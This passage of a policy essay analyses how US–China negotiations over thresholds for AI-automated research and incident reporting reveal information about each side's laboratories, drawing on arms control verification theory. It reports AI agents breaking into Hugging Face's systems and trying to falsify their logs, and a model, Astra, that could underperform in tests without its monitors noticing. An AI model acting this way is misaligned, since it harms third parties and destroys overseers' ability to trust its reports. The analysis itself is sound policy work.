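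The companies also measure themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built the index by examining internal work records such as Slack messages. Outsiders cannot repeat this measurement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

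METR (2026) reviewed an earlier self-assessment, in which Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR had access to some non-public material and concluded in May that the evidence did not adequately support the argument. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions in a survey Anthropic had cited on how its staff used the model, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because of its own later tests. A company's correct assessment of its own models can therefore give a rival little reason to believe it.

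OpenAI made its main claim on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that "according to our measurements" the company had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

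OpenAI's other figures suggest that people still direct much of the work. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The sample clause might therefore not count much of this work as AI-led. A rival who treated 3.1 as a measure of automation could badly overestimate how close OpenAI was.

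Outside checks on AI companies may improve. According to the forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only danger OpenAI tracked for its GPT-5.5 model that no outside organisation had evaluated. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own staff's. A foreign government would find their results more credible than a company's own, although some would presumably stay confidential.

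### What a rival learned about Astra before its release

OpenAI also sets thresholds for cyberattack capabilities, and its handling of one shows how a company can reveal what a model can do before releasing it. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) then reported that outside experts were asking whether the models involved had already reached OpenAI's Critical level. The experts could not settle the question using the published definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the models had not reached that level, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

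On 2 August OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra, which had no part in the break-in, had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems. Each proof took about $2,000 of computing at the company's prices, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026). A rival now knew that the model existed and was very good at mathematics.

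Five days later, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. A rival could therefore conclude, 27 days before the release, that an American laboratory probably had a much more capable hacking model.

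OpenAI made the statement more convincing by adopting safeguards that slowed its work and raised its running costs. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the cost of running the monitored models. But the training pause began after the Hugging Face break-in, so a careful analyst would not count it as separate evidence about Astra.

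OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack on the computer running it. OpenAI also revealed that it had restarted the large training run on 28 August. The runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so rivals knew when work on the successor had resumed before they could use Astra itself. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. It had not published how it trained the model or the details of the flaws.

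If American diplomats had proposed duties for Critical models in late July, Chinese analysts might have wondered what the US government had just learned. After 7 August, the same proposal would have had an obvious public explanation.

Analysts can also work out figures that a company has not stated. OpenAI reports that in the week after it restricted Astra, the computing it gave to one kind of training fell by 59.2 per cent for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2 per cent for others. The rise offset about 85 per cent of the fall. The other models must therefore have started with nearly three times as much of this computing as Astra (0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2 ≈ 2.9), which puts Astra's initial share at about a quarter.

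Such inferences can also mislead. Willison (2026), a software developer, noticed in the same publication that the median OpenAI researcher's spending on AI agents rose from about $150 a day in July to around $600 in August. His best guess was that staff had gained access to Astra. That is plausible, but OpenAI valued the usage at its public prices, so a switch to a more expensive model would raise the figure even if researchers worked as before.

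### Reading a rewritten threshold

When a company rewrites a threshold, a rival may suspect it did so because it was about to reach the old one. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it added that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy containing the threshold with version 3.0.

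Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite built on two years of experience and would make its decisions more transparent. That month, the news site Semafor described it as an easing of safety restrictions to avoid slowing development, and so as a response to competition more than a sign that Anthropic was close to an automation threshold. One headline is little evidence of how foreign governments interpreted the change.

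The notice of 10 February was better evidence than the rewritten threshold of how close Anthropic's models were to the old one. It showed that they were near enough to make the company's tests inconclusive. Inconclusive tests are also a good reason to rewrite a threshold, so the rewrite itself revealed little more.

Even the notice was a poor guide to what was happening inside the company at the time. Anthropic later found that Claude was leading less than 1 per cent of its research that month. A model may be able to do a job in tests well before staff trust it to do so at work. Six months later the share was 26 per cent, so it would have been right to treat the notice as a sign of what was coming.

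On 2 April Anthropic clarified that the new threshold's doubling of the rate of progress meant overall progress in AI capabilities. Readers had pointed out that it could also mean doubling only researchers' productivity. The difference can be large. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers work for 60 and wait for computers for 40. If they become twice as productive, the project takes 70 days, so progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. To finish in 50 days, they would have to do their 60 days of work in 10, which means working six times as fast.

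A suspicious rival could conclude that Anthropic ruled out the easier reading because it was about to meet the threshold under that reading. But companies also correct ambiguous definitions when readers complain, and Anthropic maintains that the substance did not change. The publicity a company gives a change is not a reliable sign of its importance either. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 is the only version of the framework that Google DeepMind has published without a press release. The company may have been playing down something important, or it may have thought the changes too dull to announce.

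### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek release the weights of many of their models, so American analysts can download and test them. Analysts can also compare public ratings, such as those from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, reports that in March 2026 Anthropic scored 1,503, Alibaba 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58 per cent of the time. This small gap measures the quality of released models' answers, and analysts can infer almost nothing from it about how much of Alibaba's research is done by AI.

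METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies. None is Chinese, though the list may be out of date, since it still cites Anthropic's policy of May 2025. Chinese organisations have studied the risks, however. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The laboratory also tested models for several dangers and reported that none had crossed the lower of its two warning lines for uncontrolled AI research. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and testing a model does not show how a company uses it in-house.

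Few people yet expect any laboratory to publish a figure for AI-led research, so if a Chinese company publishes none, that is little evidence that it is hiding a high one. Even Anthropic calls its index a prototype, and it is still urging other developers to publish comparable measurements.

The imbalance would still matter in negotiations. In the earlier example, a near state was twice as likely as a far one to propose a high threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese analysts have read the American figures and already put the chance that the United States is near at 0.95, while American analysts have less to go on and put the chance for China at 0.3. If each country proposes a high threshold, the Chinese estimate rises only to about 0.97, while the American one rises to 0.46. China would reveal much more than the United States by making the same proposal, so it has more reason to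 avoid naming a number. The imbalance may persist, because OpenAI and its American competitors now also have to meet disclosure rules in California and the European Union.

### What the companies leave out

American diplomats arguably have few secrets left to reveal about how close the country's laboratories are to automating AI research. A 2026 open letter, reproduced by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, states that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". OpenAI has named March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has publicly called for AI companies to slow down. An American delegation that behaved as if automation were close would be expressing a view the companies have already made public.

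But the companies decide what to publish, and they leave out a lot. According to Fortune (2026), another unreleased model played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI has deactivated it without naming it publicly. The public learned of that model because of the break-in, and a model that had not been involved in one might have stayed secret. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* notes that Anthropic did not specify how close its systems were to building their own successors. OpenAI plans to keep reporting its progress while balancing openness against protecting security and proprietary information.

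The companies may also underestimate their own models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI found this when it pushed the model to evade the monitors, and it has not reported Astra doing so unprompted. If a future model did, the company might publish a figure in good faith that was too low, and its government would negotiate from that figure.

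Published figures also give only a minimum for the level of automation at a country's most automated laboratory. The duties in the sample clause begin when any laboratory in the country passes the threshold. Anthropic's index shows that at least one American laboratory had reached 26 per cent in August 2026, but another might already have been at 40. If the United States then refused a threshold of 25 per cent, China would learn almost nothing. If it refused one of 80 per cent, Chinese analysts would have to consider whether the US government disliked the duties, had misjudged its own companies or had seen an unreleased system that was already close to 80.

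## The US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but their governments did not agree to resume the talks until May 2026. By late November 2026, neither had publicly proposed a threshold for automated AI research. The record is still useful because it includes a refusal to discuss runaway AI, an open admission that Americans can use the talks to learn about Chinese AI, and a first attempt to agree on what the two countries must tell each other.

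### Geneva, May 2024

The United States sent technical experts to Geneva, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, similarly recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans outlined the areas of greatest shared risk while the Chinese complained about restrictions on chips. Sun (2026) gives a blander Chinese summary in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, listing the topics as technological risks, global governance and issues of mutual concern.

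If the American accounts are right, the United States disclosed more than China did. It showed its priorities by naming the risks it thought most serious, and Guest and Williams warn that listeners may infer capabilities from priorities. China's complaint confirmed that export controls were hurting it, but Chinese companies and leaders have said so repeatedly in public.

MacCarthy and Schonander regard the mismatch between the delegations as a mistake, because it let the discussion drift into politics and trade. The mismatch may have suited China, though, because a diplomat who has never worked in a laboratory cannot accidentally reveal how one operates. There is no evidence that China chose its delegates for this reason.

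Americans drew different conclusions from the Chinese refusal to discuss runaway AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, took it as sincere, telling the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese were less convinced than Americans of the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and so found the extreme risks abstract. Daniel Remler, who joined the talks for the State Department, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He thinks instead that it has fallen behind, and notes that leaders of Chinese laboratories openly complain about a shortage of computing power. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says some Americans also suspect that China's emphasis on practical applications could be "a fake out" for a hidden AGI programme.

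Chinese diplomats might have refused to discuss the subject in any of these cases, so the refusal alone could not show which was true. China also has a reason to look weak. The newspaper describes a pattern in earlier negotiations, including those on joining the World Trade Organization, in which Beijing said it was behind and won concessions as a result.

China's public language has since changed. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* reports that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law, names recursive self-improvement as a risk, along with models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. In September 2026 China's spy chief warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*,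 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes the change to Chinese officials watching American incidents very closely. This explanation is simpler than supposing that Chinese laboratories have begun to see such behaviour themselves.

A US official told the same newspaper that the spy chief's article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi Jinping's government. The remark may have been a small disclosure, since it implied that Washington had another way of knowing what that thinking was.

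### What each side suspects

Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, has openly described dialogue as a way to learn about a rival's AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her telling an audience in San Francisco in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, and what its successes and failures are. If Americans shut themselves out, she argued, they would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

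Chu no longer works for the government, so her remarks don't show what instructions American delegates receive. But they appeared in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, where Chinese officials preparing for the dialogue could easily read them. If those officials expect American delegates to gather intelligence, they have a good reason to keep China's best-informed experts at home.

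Chinese writers object more to pressure and exclusion than to spying. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, writes that Washington increasingly treats AI as a matter of strategic competition. Li Yan (2026), in *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, argues that responsible countries must not use core technology as a bargaining chip. Li heads an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. The state broadcaster's CCTV News (2026), in the commentary *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”*, asks who will write the rules and warns that standards made without China would not win wide acceptance.

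Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally distrust any American proposal to limit a capability and see it as "a trap". McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China could therefore refuse an American threshold because of this general view of arms control, regardless of how close Chinese laboratories are to reaching it.

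McGuire has a suspicion of his own, that Beijing treats safety dialogues as a chance to get the technology it needs to catch up.

### From the September agreement to Shenzhen

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. As of early September, the last official dialogue was still the one in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Officials discussed AI in talks the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, and the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of certain AI incidents that affect national security.

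The leaders' agreement is only a few sentences long. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The leaders agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, to meet again in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two versions are almost the same, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Neither version defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

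People close to the Chinese negotiators told CCTV News that the two sides had very little time, so they mainly stated their attitudes and concerns and left specific issues for November. Either government could have signed such a general text regardless of what its laboratories were doing, so a rival could learn almost nothing from the signature.

Accounts of the channel's progress differ. In early October, Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society said in CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) that he understood it was already running. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

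The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent's prepared remarks. He expected the dialogue to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Guest and Williams warn that delegates could easily disclose something in such an exchange. If a Chinese expert explained how to test a model that hides its abilities from evaluators, Americans might conclude that a Chinese laboratory had such a model. An American who gave the same explanation would reveal less, because OpenAI has already published such a finding about Astra.

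Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both Bessent's account and one from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

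Before the May summit, McGuire had argued that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen understanding appears to go further. But it is unwritten and does not define "major" actions, so agreeing to it required little of either country and revealed little to either about how the other uses AI.

On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A threshold for research automation would go further, and no public account of the talks up to that date mentions one, though officials could have raised the idea privately. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

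### What a threshold for incidents would reveal

The two governments will need to agree on which incidents to report if the channel is to be useful. CCTV News adds that they must settle how quickly to report them, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to do so. Experts quoted by VOA differ on where to start. Kyle Chan expects a focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an unintended AI cyberattack that closes a hospital. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution includes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research.

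These suggestions would disclose different amounts.

| Incident to report | What the other country may already know | What a notice could add |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven attack shuts down a hospital there | The damage | Whose system caused it, and that nobody intended it |
| An AI agent enters a computer system there without permission | Perhaps nothing | The break-in, the agent's skill and how soon its owner noticed |
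| An AI agent escapes from a test inside a laboratory | Probably nothing | That the system exists, and what work it was doing |

A threshold based on harm reveals the least because the injured country can see most of the evidence for itself. Reports of accidents inside laboratories would bear most directly on automated research. If a government reported that an agent had misbehaved while training another model, its rival would learn that laboratories in that country used agents to train models.

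A notice might also need supporting evidence. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. A convincing answer might include the agents' instructions and activity logs, which would reveal far more than the notice. Even the logs might not convince the other government, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs.

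The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI did not know its agents had broken out until Hugging Face alerted it. If the victim had been Chinese, an honest American notice would have disclosed both the agents' skill and a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring.

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary that draws on CNN's reporting, describes how an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The resulting report wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board it in spring 2026 when a senior analyst caught the mistake. If they had boarded it, a truthful explanation to Beijing would have revealed that American intelligence used chatbots for such work, which CNN made public in September.

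Each side's position on the threshold could also be informative. American companies have already disclosed several break-ins by their agents, so the United States could propose reporting such events without revealing much. If China asked to be notified when agents escape from laboratory tests, American analysts might suspect that a Chinese laboratory had had such an escape, though the request could equally be a response to the American cases.

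Huxiu reports that the two sides have not settled who decides whether a threat is serious, or whether one side may set the reporting threshold alone. The commentary comes from a personal blog, so it is weak evidence of what negotiators said. If each government kept its own private threshold, neither would have to reveal a number in the talks, but their notices would be hard to compare. If one country sent three notices in a year and the other sent 30, the second might use more agents, detect more of their mistakes, or report smaller ones. An agreed threshold would mostly rule out the last explanation, so each side could learn more from counting the other's notices.

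### Changing risk levels instead of a red line

Shortly after the September summit, Liu Chong, who directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at CICIR, proposed that the United States and China adjust their response as the risk changes instead of setting abstract red lines. He argued that AI is changing too fast for governments to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous systems. 최 relays the South China Morning Post's account of the proposal in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*.

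Liu wants the two countries to begin by agreeing on criteria for deciding when an AI system's autonomy becomes dangerous, which behaviours count as security incidents, and when developers should slow or stop training as risks grow. He says neither country would have to share its core technology or model parameters.

Whether this would disclose less than a red line depends on how the two governments set the levels. On a 100-point scale of automation, a country that says it is below a single red line at 50 places itself within a 50-point range, while a country that declares its level in a system with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 places itself within a 25-point range. The governments would also have to bargain over three numbers instead of one, and might have to do so again whenever they revised the system.

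They could avoid this by setting one warning level for both countries and raising it in response to public evidence, such as a published test result or a known break-in. Neither would then have to declare where its own laboratories stood. But if one government asked to raise the level without public evidence, the other would want to know what the first had seen.

Liu's third criterion, a rule for when developers must slow or stop training, also brings back the original problem, because somebody must eventually decide what level of risk triggers it. His proposal could postpone that decision until the two sides understand each other better, which may be its main advantage.

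A shared vocabulary might prevent some false inferences. A researcher tells CCTV News that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". The broadcaster adds that the two countries classify risks differently, so their officials may not mean the same thing by a "major risk". If a Chinese delegate misunderstood a question about such a risk and refused to discuss it, an American could take the refusal as evasion. Negotiators could build on earlier work. Tsinghua University's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) reports that the university's security centre and Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues since 2019 and have each published three studies of AI terms.

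American officials may still be wary of a plan from a think tank with links to Chinese intelligence, particularly because Liu wants American companies to take the lead in publishing information about risks. He says this is because many of the most advanced American models are closed to outside inspection. That is a fair concern, though Chinese laboratories would also learn more about their competitors from the published information.

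The plan is poor evidence of China's negotiating position, because even CICIR's experts disagree. Li Yan, unlike Liu, wants the two countries to draw red lines for high-risk behaviour, alongside a system of warnings and incident notices.

### Seeking limits, or talking without signing

Some Americans want the dialogue to lead to limits on AI development. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that sharing research and agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns could help both countries keep AI under human control while they compete. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI calls recursive self-improvement the most likely "point of no return" and wants an international regime in which the United States and China monitor each other to ensure that neither pursues it. This monitoring would require each country to let the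 other see much of its laboratories' work.

Such proposals have little official support. Senior American officials doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Others want to talk without signing anything. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* relies on two precedents. After Japan left the Washington naval treaty system in 1934, the remaining members found that they had planned their fleets around limits their rival no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built a vast weapons programme. R Street expects AI agreements to fail in similar ways because cheating would take little effort and be hard to detect, and claims that outsiders cannot tell a compliant research programme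 from one that breaks the rules. This claim is a serious objection to limits on research automation, but it is too sweeping for limits on computing power, which inspectors could at least partly check.

MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose bargaining, at least for now. They want specialists from both governments to meet often and exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side changing its policy in return for a concession. They would consider red lines only after the two countries had rebuilt some trust.

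Under this approach, neither government would have to make offers that a rival could interpret. It would not necessarily disclose less, because the specialists would spend their time explaining how they test and control models. A hotline that carries only urgent warnings would reveal less than regular seminars on testing.

McGuire favours a narrow safety dialogue now and limits on AI later. He puts the American lead at eight months and wants tighter export controls to stretch it to 18 or 24. If China believed the gap was wide and growing, he argues, it would probably see even modest limits on American AI as in its interest. His strategy therefore depends on Chinese leaders knowing roughly how far ahead the American laboratories are. It would be less likely to work if they learned in the talks that the gap was smaller than they had feared.

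## Precision, secrecy and whether disclosure does harm

If American and Chinese negotiators take up automated research, they will have to decide how precise to make the clause covering it. A more precise clause would help each government tell when its duties begin, but each may have to reveal more to reach agreement.

### Three versions of the sample clause

The loosest version might require each party to notify the other "when AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research". Agreeing to this would reveal little except that a party takes the subject seriously. It would give the parties a common topic and some basis for a complaint, but each government could interpret "substantial" to suit its own laboratories. As with the undefined "explosion" in the test ban treaty and the SALT clause on telemetry, the parties would argue about the meaning only later, and any disclosure needed to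 win that argument would also come then.

A second version could name the indicator, the share of research tasks that AI leads, without setting a level. The parties might exchange figures every year and meet if either figure rose sharply. Laboratories would then know what to record, and each government could follow the trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that laboratories start collecting such data in standard formats. They could keep the data private at first and later share the indicators, or only totals, with regulators and trusted evaluators.

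But the parties would first have to choose an indicator, and their preferences could be revealing. Chan and colleagues also propose measuring capital's share of spending on AI research. If a delegation rejected the task share and asked for the capital share, its rival might suspect that the delegation's laboratories would score lower on the capital share. But the delegation might equally prefer it because its country's laboratories keep good accounts and poor task logs.

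The third version keeps the sample clause, with its figure of 50 per cent, and adds a procedure for testing whether a laboratory has reached it. Both governments could then work out in advance whether a duty applied, and could check an accusation. For this, they would have to bargain over the number, and each could draw inferences from the other's offers. They would also have to explain how their laboratories divide up work, and eventually open some records.

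The test becomes more intrusive as it becomes more accurate. Suppose inspectors pick tasks at random from a laboratory's log and read each one to judge whether AI led it. If the true share is near 50 per cent, a sample of 100 tasks gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. A sample of 400 gives about 5 points, and one of 2,400 gives about 2. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and inspectors learn something about the laboratory's work from each task they read. The margin a government asks for may also reveal how close its laboratories are to the threshold, since a 10-point error matters much less to a government whose laboratories are at 20 per cent than to one whose laboratories are at 45.

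Older treaties could often rely on physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell them apart by measurements that any trained expert could confirm. No instrument measures whether AI led a research task, so inspectors would have to judge from records and would need to see more of them.

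### The transparency–security trade-off

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Governments usually explain their reluctance to sign them by saying that the other side would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could settle this worry by letting inspectors in, but often won't because the inspectors would also learn other things.

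In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. An agreement has to meet two requirements. The first is transparency, which means that monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. Suppose a secret effort succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded with probability τ. The model assumes that success becomes known at once, so the monitoring state finds out with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 0.4 and τ is 0.5, this probability is 0.7. The agreement deters cheating if this probability, multiplied by the benefits the cheater would lose, is at least as large as the expected gain from arming minus the cost of arming.

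The assumption that success becomes known at once fits AI badly. Coe and Vaynman justify it by saying that a newly armed state would want to show its strength in order to bargain. But a government whose laboratories had automated their research might prefer to keep quiet and extend its lead, in which case the chance of discovery in the example would be only 0.5.

The second requirement is security. What the inspectors learn must not give the watching state so much of an advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If cheating remains worthwhile until τ reaches 0.7, and the inspected state cannot safely allow more than 0.5, no agreement is possible. Without the security requirement, the two states could always reach a deal by adding inspectors, however tempting it was to cheat.

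The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s avoided the problem because battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could do the monitoring. A similar agreement on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, and the great powers did not reach one. Britain resisted inspections partly because it had let its stocks of war material run down. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" and show France that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little.

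The INF talks show that governments can change their minds about how severe the trade-off is. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see too much. In the second round it asked for continuous access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had objected to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In a later book, Vaynman puts more weight on domestic politics, arguing that upheaval in Washington and Moscow made each side less sure of the other's intentions and so more willing to risk an agreement with strict monitoring. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence for the trade-off than it first appears.

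The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three sets of cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

The trade-off could well be severe for automated research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that AI research needs relatively few chips. Outside monitoring would therefore be weak, and the records that could replace it also contain the laboratories' best ideas. Coe and Vaynman expect a milder trade-off where the press is free and civilian firms own the sites, which partly fits American AI companies. However, a model that can break into well-defended computers matters to national security whoever owns it.

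### What a refusal to be inspected suggests

Coe and Vaynman's theory is about what inspectors learn under an agreement, so it should be applied with some care to bargaining over terms. In the model, each state already knows everything about the other except whether it is secretly arming. That includes how much the other would lose by admitting inspectors, so a state learns nothing new about the other's reasons from a refusal.

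Real governments don't know this, as the paper's own example of Iraq shows. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. The most contested sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for both concealing weapons work and protecting his life. He had good reason to be afraid, since the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Some American analysts suggested that this fear explained the obstruction, but senior officials took it as evidence of hidden weapons, a mistake that contributed to the 2003 war.

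A government could refuse a test of AI-led tasks for a similar reason, to keep its laboratories' methods secret. Its rival might then conclude that the laboratories were about to pass 50 per cent.

### How doubts and demands feed one another

Daley argues that in AI these problems could reinforce one another. A government that fears spying limits the data it hands over. The other side is then less sure that the government is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

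Better technology might not break this cycle. AI tools could help inspectors find a forbidden training run, but they could also extract more from harmless-looking reports, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected government must also consider what a rival could learn five years later by running better systems on stored data. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

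Opponents could object to the third version of the sample clause on many points. They could ask how inspectors would treat a project split between two companies, how large an error the parties should tolerate, or how soon a new way of working would make the definition of a task obsolete. Some of these objections would be sound, while others would come from people who opposed any agreement.

Daley bases his argument on the history of nuclear verification and does not estimate how strong the cycle would be for AI. In the INF talks, fear of spying had the opposite effect, leading the United States to ask for less access, which helped produce a treaty. Daley adds that none of this matters unless both sides want an agreement. A government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival.

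### When it helps for a rival to know

All these arguments treat disclosure as a drawback. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead examine how it affects the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. In their model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its performance in the race is its capability minus that level. The winner then uses the technology. If it chose a safety level of 0.8, it succeeds with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster for both states with probability 0.2. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. A rival's safe victory is worth less than 1 to the loser, and its value falls to 0 as enmity grows.

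Decisiveness (m) is how much a small lead in performance affects who wins the race. A state's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)). If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance rises from 50 to 55 per cent when m is 2, and to 73 per cent when m is 10. States therefore have more reason to cut safety when m is higher.

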